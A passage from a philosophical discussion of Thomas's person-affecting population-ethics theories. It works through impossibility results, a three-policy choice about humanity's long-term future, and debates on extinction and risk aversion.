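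- It can still permit creating Amy alone, although the third option would be better for her, give Bobby a good life and make the two equal.
- It can permit creating both, although Bobby could have had 100, or any higher number we like.
- It can permit only creating Bobby. But then adding an option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create Amy alone.

Both of Thomas's narrow theories permit only creating Bobby alone. We ought to create both people rather than Amy alone, with strength 9. We ought to create Bobby alone rather than both, with strength 80 on the soft view and 90 on the hard one. Thornley compares this to an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, learns that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. A defender can answer that the extra option changes Amy's situation, because she could now have had 10 instead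 of 1. Campbell and Kaczmarek consider this kind of reply in a similar case.

Wide views require us to create Bobby rather than Amy from the start, so the extra option changes nothing. They face a problem when we make the decisions one after the other. Suppose that pulling a left lever creates Amy with welfare 1, and pulling a right lever prevents the existence of Bobby, who would have welfare 100. If we must pull both levers or neither, a wide view forbids pulling them. If we can pull them separately, the Asymmetry lets us create Amy and later decline to create Bobby.

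If pulling both is now permissible, the verdict depends on whether someone has tied two levers together. If pulling both is still wrong, whether we may decline to create Bobby depends on what we did about Amy, perhaps decades earlier. Such a view can even forbid someone to have a child who would have a wonderful life, because they once declined to have a child whose life would have been better. Thornley shows that every wide view must give weight either to tying the levers or to past choices, even if its verdict depends on what the agent foresaw or intended. Thomas sets sequences of choices aside, so his wide theories do not yet resolve this problem.

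### Campbell's impossibility result

Campbell proves a more general result, which doesn't involve choosing between different new people. It covers any theory on which an option is permissible if it does no comparative or existential harm. Campbell counts Thomas's theories among these. The classification fits the 2019 narrow theories, because N and B are never negative for a harmless option, so R never favors an alternative. Any such theory must accept one of four consequences:

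- There are moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong.
- We may give everyone who exists a bad life when we could have given them, and some additional people, equally good lives.
- Adding an option can require us to make a person worse off, even though she is the only person whom the less harmful option harms.
- There is no limit to how much more harm a permissible option may do than its alternatives, or to how many more people it may harm.

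The proof uses variants of what Campbell calls the Sadistic Dominance Case:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | −9 | 1 | −10 |
| Fred | does not exist | 1 | 1,000 |

If only Options 1 and 3 are available, Option 1 harms nobody, so it is permissible and Option 3 is not required. If Option 2 is also available, Option 1 harms Ella, but Option 3 harms her more, so if we reject the third consequence, Option 3 is still not required. Unless this is a dilemma, Option 1 or Option 2 must then be permissible. Permitting Option 1 means accepting the second consequence, since Ella has a bad life and both people could have had good ones. If Option 2 is chosen, Fred loses 999 units. If we replace Fred with enough people and make their loss large enough, permitting Option 2 means accepting the fourth consequence.

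All four of Thomas's theories permit only Option 3, so they accept the third consequence. We must reduce Ella's welfare from −9 (Option 1) to −10 (Option 3) because Option 2 is available, which would have given her 1 but which we may not choose. Under Thomas's formulas, we ought to choose Option 2 over Option 1 with strength 10, and Option 3 over Option 2 with strength 988. Between Options 1 and 3, the soft views favor neither (strength 0), and the hard views favor Option 1 with strength 1, which is too weak to affect the result.

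Campbell and Kaczmarek describe a case where the loss is much larger than one unit. We can leave George at 100 and not create Jane, give him 101 and create Jane with 0, or give him −100 and create Jane with 202. The soft views let us leave George at 100 if the second option is unavailable, but require us to give him −100 if it is available. Campbell and Kaczmarek trace the problem to the pairwise method, which ignores the fact that the person harmed by the first option is harmed more by the third.

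The hard views avoid this verdict about George, but they lead to an even stronger form of the second consequence. If Ella has −20 under Option 3, the reason to choose Option 1 over Option 3 has strength 11, so it is stronger than the reason to choose Option 2 over Option 1, which has strength 10. Beatpath then permits only Option 1, so we must leave Ella with a bad life when she and Fred could both have had good ones.

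Campbell considers the fourth consequence the least objectionable. We could accept it by giving absolute priority to people who exist anyway, which would require Option 2. But then we would have to give one existing person 101 and any number of new people 1 each, rather than give everyone 99.

Campbell also considers a defense of the third consequence, on which good new lives can indirectly decide the choice between options that both harm someone. He objects that it fits the letter of the Asymmetry but not its spirit. A case from Tomi Francis, which Thornley presents, raises the same worry about Thomas's theories. A hundred people exist, each with welfare 40. The first option is to leave things as they are. The second is to raise the hundred to 41 and create ten billion others with 41. The third is to leave the hundred at 40 and create the same ten billion with 100. We ought to choose the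 second option over the first, with strength 100, and the third over the second, so all four theories permit only the third. This does not contradict the Asymmetry, which Thomas states only for choices between two options. But the first and third options differ only in ten billion happy lives, and we have to create those lives once the second option is available.

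## Three policies for humanity's future

Thomas ends the 2019 paper by applying his four theories to a simplified choice about the long-term future. A great future contains a huge number of lives, all well worth living. A drab future contains just as many people, but their lives are on average barely worth living. An extinct future contains no future lives at all. We have three options:

- **A:** keep the status quo, which will probably lead to a great future but has equal, low probabilities of leading to a drab or an extinct one.
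- **B:** replace the possible extinct future with a great one, at some cost to present people.
- **C:** replace the possible drab future with a great one, at the same cost.

Thomas assumes that B and C have the same expected total welfare, and that Expected Totalism permits both and forbids A. No one in the drab future would exist in the great future that would replace it under C, but otherwise our choice does not affect who exists. The drab future contains both good and bad lives, and the expected badness of the bad ones is greater than the loss to present people.

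### The arithmetic

Thomas gives no welfare levels, so these numbers are illustrative. A great future has 1,000 lives at welfare level 10. A drab one has 900 lives at 1 and 100 at −9, which add up to zero, so B and C have equal expected total welfare. Under A, the drab and extinct futures each have a probability of 1%. B and C each lower present people's total welfare by 5 units.

| | 98% | 1% | 1% | Cost to present people |
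|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | great | drab | extinct | 0 |
| B | great | drab | great | 5 |
| C | great | great, with different people | extinct | 5 |

Under Expected Totalism, B and C each add 1% of 10,000, or 100 units, for a cost of 5.

Present people lose 5 units under C compared with A, but C removes a 1% chance of bad lives with a total welfare of −900, which is worth 9 units. The good lives also count in favor of C, so they have nothing to offset, and both narrow views favor C with strength 4. On the wide views, each option has 10 contingent people in expectation, with an average welfare of 10 under C and 0 under A. That gives 100 units in favor of C, or 95 after subtracting the loss to present people.

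B differs from A only in the cost and in the chance of 1,000 extra good lives, since the people in the drab future exist either way. The soft views let those lives offset the cost, so they permit either option. The hard views don't allow this offset, so they favor A with strength 5.

B and C have the same cost. C has 9 units less expected badness than B, but also 9 units less expected welfare in good lives (100 instead of 109), and these differences cancel out on the narrow views. On the wide views, B has 20 contingent people in expectation, with an average welfare of 5, and C has 10, with an average welfare of 10. If we match the 10 people in C with 10 of those in B, C is ahead by 50. The remaining 10 people in B have a total welfare of 50, which offsets C's lead on the wide soft view but not on the wide hard view.

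| | C over A | B over A | C over B | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow soft | 4 | 0 | 0 | B and C |
| Narrow hard | 4 | −5 | 0 | C |
| Wide soft | 95 | 0 | 0 | B and C |
| Wide hard | 95 | −5 | 50 | C |

The last column uses the beatpath rule, which matters most for the narrow hard view. That view permits either B or C when these are the only options. When A is also available, a chain leads from B through A to C but none leads back from C to B, so only C is permissible.

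All four theories thus forbid the status quo, and none requires us to remove the risk of extinction. Thomas expected the theories to lean against B, given the Asymmetry. He finds it more surprising that they all reject A, especially that the narrow soft view does, because it seems the most permissive of the four.

### How much depends on the bad lives

On the narrow views, the only reason against A is the 9 units of expected badness in the drab future. If the loss to present people is 12 units instead of 5, it exceeds that badness by 3. The narrow hard view then requires A, while the narrow soft view permits all three options because the good lives under C offset the remaining 3 units. The wide views still favor C over A, with strength 88.

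The results are the same if we keep the cost at 5 but give everyone in the drab future a welfare of 1, so that there are no bad lives. The narrow soft view permits A and the narrow hard view requires it, even though C would replace a thousand lives at 1 with a thousand at 10. The wide views count this as an expected improvement of 90, so they still forbid A.

Thomas can reply that in a very large future, even a tiny proportion of bad lives would amount to a very large number. If one life in a million is bad in a drab future of 10^20 people, there are 10^14 bad lives. If that future has a 1% chance of occurring, the expected number of bad lives is 10^12, over a hundred times the present population. But a policy might change the probability by only one in a billion, as in Thomas's opening example. It would then prevent 100,000 bad lives in expectation, which could justify only a modest sacrifice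 by eight billion people. Applying the narrow views therefore requires estimates of how common bad lives would be and how much we can do about them, whereas applying the wide views requires only the difference in average welfare.

The narrow hard view also depends on how good lives offset bad ones. The formula compares the good lives in the two options before offsetting. If the good lives in the drab future instead offset the bad ones in the same future, their 9 units cancel the 9 units of badness. Only the loss of 5 remains, so the view requires A. Thomas tentatively rejects this version because of what it implies in Case 18, but the choice between versions determines whether the theory requires or forbids improving the future.

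### When extinction would kill people

The case leaves out what extinction would do to people alive now. In the talk, Thomas points out that an extinction event would kill about eight billion people, and that if the Asymmetry is right, those deaths would be what really matters. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns 2017) reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, which judges acts by whether we can justify them to each person. Finneron-Burns counts the suffering, death and psychological trauma of existing people against extinction, but not the loss of future people or of civilization.

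Suppose extinction would reduce present people's welfare by 1,000 units, an expected loss of 10. B then benefits them on balance, since it otherwise reduces their welfare by only 5, and all four theories favor B over A. Both narrow views now require B even when C is available. The wide soft view permits either B or C, and the wide hard view still requires C. Thomas says it would be difficult to adjust the case so that any of his theories required B, but he assumes throughout that B leaves present people worse off on balance.

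Extinction would harm present people, which gives a defender of the Asymmetry an ordinary reason to prevent it. On the narrow soft view, however, bad future lives can cancel that reason. Suppose extinction would harm present people by 500 units, and preventing it would lead to a future with 900 lives at 10 and 100 at −9. The 500 units count for preventing extinction and the 900 units of badness count against it, for a total of −400. The good lives can only raise this total to zero, so it is permissible to let everyone die. On the other three theories, the good lives cancel the bad ones without reducing the weight of the harm to present people, so there is a requirement of strength 500 to prevent extinction.

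The problem gets worse with realistic numbers, because a long future could easily contain more bad lives than there are people alive today. It is arguably more serious for the narrow soft view than the view's permissiveness about new happy lives.

### When the future would be bad on balance

Now suppose that the future would contain 400 lives at 10 and 600 at −10, for an average of −2. If extinction would not make present people worse off, for example because everyone freely decided not to have children, all four theories require us to allow it. The good lives offset 4,000 of the 6,000 units of badness, leaving 2,000.

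If extinction would also harm present people, the theories differ on when we must prevent it. The narrow hard view and both wide views require us to prevent it once the loss to present people exceeds 2,000. The narrow soft view permits either choice while the loss is between 2,000 and 6,000, and requires us to prevent extinction only above 6,000. Below 6,000, the bad lives still outweigh the loss to present people, and the good lives can make creating the future permissible but not obligatory.

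These verdicts concern a choice between a bad future and no future. If we could instead turn the bad future into a great one without sacrificing anything, all four theories would permit that too.

### Why extinction seems bad

Many people think that extinction would be terrible even if nobody suffered or died early because of it. Jonathan Glover imagines such a case, in which a pill would give everyone now alive a better life but make them all infertile. The soft views permit us to take the pill or not, provided future lives would be good enough to offset what present people give up. The hard views require us to take it, just as they require us to choose A over B.

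Jeff McMahan thinks taking the pill would make things worse, and that the explanation must refer to the people who would never live. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, reconstructs his argument in three steps: people who might never exist matter for their own sakes, they matter whether or not they exist in the outcome we are evaluating, and a happy life benefits the person who lives it.

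Roberts accepts all three steps but argues that McMahan's conclusion doesn't follow without a further claim, that a person's loss counts against an outcome even if she never exists in it. Roberts suggests that her loss may count only in outcomes where she does exist. If so, the loss counts when we create a child whose life is avoidably miserable but not when we fail to create a happy child, although both children matter. McMahan cannot assume that this distinction is false, because it is what he and defenders of the Asymmetry disagree about.

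Roberts holds that extinction is neither better nor worse than survival, other things equal, as long as no available alternative would be better still for the additional people, so she leaves the intuition unexplained. A defender of the Asymmetry can say that a real extinction would involve early deaths and grief, or that humanity's survival has value apart from anyone's welfare, but must otherwise give up the intuition.

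Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, warns that the second of these replies may not work if we understand the Asymmetry as a claim about which outcomes are better:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Beom-seok | does not exist | 1 | 5 |

Outcome 3 is not better than Outcome 1, since it only adds a good life. But Outcome 3 is better than Outcome 2, where total wellbeing is lower and less equally shared. So Outcome 2 can't be better than Outcome 1 either, even though it improves Afryea's life and the only other change is an added good life. The added life cancels out the benefit to Afryea, and good future lives might likewise cancel out the value of humanity's survival.

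Thomas's theories avoid this because they compare each pair separately and allow the verdicts to be intransitive. They require choosing Outcome 2 over Outcome 1, with strength 1. If we added to his formulas a reason to preserve humanity, good future lives would support the same option as that reason, so they would not offset it.

Roberts and Thomas also disagree about why we may create a future that will contain some bad lives. In McMahan's example, we can populate a distant planet with many happy people and a smaller number of miserable ones. Thomas would permit this because the good lives offset the bad ones. Roberts permits it because each possible person has a good chance of a good life, just as we may take a risk for our own child's sake. She still thinks the outcome is worse than leaving the planet empty. Her reasoning doesn't apply if we know in advance which people will be miserable,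 whereas Thomas's Statewise Supervenience rules out treating that case differently from one where we don't know.

### Suffering within good lives

The narrow views give us no reason to replace a drab future without bad lives with a great one containing different people. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, proposes a view that can give us such a reason without implying a duty to create happy people. Thomas's theories consider only whether a life is good or bad overall, whereas Pummer counts the suffering within each life as a reason against creating it, even if the life is well worth living. On Pummer's view, the happiness in a life can make creating the person permissible, but never required.

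In Thomas's basic case, we can create no one, create Amy with 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, or create Bobby with the same amount of happiness and no suffering. We are permitted to create no one. If Amy were the only person we could create, her happiness would justify creating her. But her life would contain no more happiness than Bobby's, so creating her instead of him is unjustified and wrong. Thomas's narrow views, however, permit creating either, because both lives are good.

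The view is less straightforward if one life is better only because it contains more happiness. If Amy would have 40 years of happiness and Bobby 60, and neither would suffer, Pummer permits either choice. He thinks most people who find this wrong are not really imagining a life without any suffering, boredom or frustration.

More realistically, a longer life contains more happiness and more suffering. Suppose Amy would have 40 years of happiness and six months of suffering, and Bobby 60 years and nine months. Bobby's suffering gives us a stronger reason against creating him than Amy's gives us against creating her. To favor Bobby, Pummer adds the principle that extra happiness can "silence" some of the reason against creating a person, so that this part no longer counts. If Bobby's 20 extra years of happiness silence more than three months of his suffering, we ought to create him rather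 than Amy. Pummer leaves open how much suffering a given amount of happiness silences. Applying the principle to a great future would require an answer, because people in that future would surely suffer too.

He also leaves open how to weigh these reasons against costs to existing people, so we cannot calculate a verdict on the three policies. He concludes that we have strong reasons to improve the future, including by tackling climate change, but that the happiness of future people gives us no duty to avoid extinction. This conclusion is close to Thomas's result in the three-policy case, and it does not depend on any future life being bad overall.

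Pummer is more cautious about small probabilities. He considers a choice between saving 100 existing people and taking a one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10^20 happy people. Thomas's soft views permit the gamble because the expected number of happy lives is a hundred billion. Pummer does not commit to multiplying the happiness by its probability, so his view need not permit it.

### Risk aversion and hastening extinction

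Thomas mostly assumes that we should be neutral about risk. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that risk aversion could lead even a total utilitarian to favor extinction. In his model, a long happy future is worth 10^19 units and has a probability of one in 100,000, while a long miserable one is worth −10^19 and has a probability of one in ten million. Shorter or mediocre futures and near-term extinction account for the remaining probability. Survival has a very high expected value in this model because the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

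Risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Lara Buchak defends, lets a person give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities. One moderately risk-averse version squares the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The long happy future is the best outcome, so its weight falls from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion. The weight of the long miserable future, the worst outcome, roughly doubles to two in ten million. The miserable future then has two thousand times the weight of the happy one, and making extinction slightly more likely counts as an improvement. Pettigrew does not say whether we should accept this conclusion or take it as a reason to reject one of the premises.

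Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject Pettigrew's argument at several points. Pettigrew suggests that we should combine the risk attitudes of everyone our choice affects, perhaps giving more weight to the risk-averse. But our choices affect which people will exist, and so which attitudes they will have. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who would be risk-averse and equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, or wait and have a different child, who would be risk-loving and certain to have a satisfactory life. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk would favor the other choice.

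Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that hastening extinction is the best response, even if we should be very risk-averse. We could instead work against things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. They argue that, for any given reduction in the probability of a miserable future, it is better to raise the probability of a happy or middling future than that of extinction. People are also unlikely to stop having children voluntarily, and the realistic ways of causing extinction, such as war or extreme climate change, could leave survivors with the miserable future we wanted to avoid.

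A defender of the Asymmetry can use only part of this reply. A miserable future's bad lives can be avoided by replacing it with either a great future or extinction, and if both options are equally bad for present people, all of Thomas's theories permit either. The practical objection remains, since war would harm present people and might make bad future lives more likely.

Thomas's three principles also exclude Pettigrew's kind of risk aversion. Suppose a future of 1,000 people has a 60% chance of giving them all a welfare level of 10 and a 40% chance of giving them all −10. Squaring the probability of the good outcome gives it a weight of 0.36 and leaves 0.64 for the bad one, so the gamble is worse than extinction. But if 600 people would certainly have 10 and 400 would certainly have −10, total welfare is positive and survival is better on the same theory. Under Thomas's principles, we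 must treat the two choices alike because the expected number of people at each welfare level is the same.
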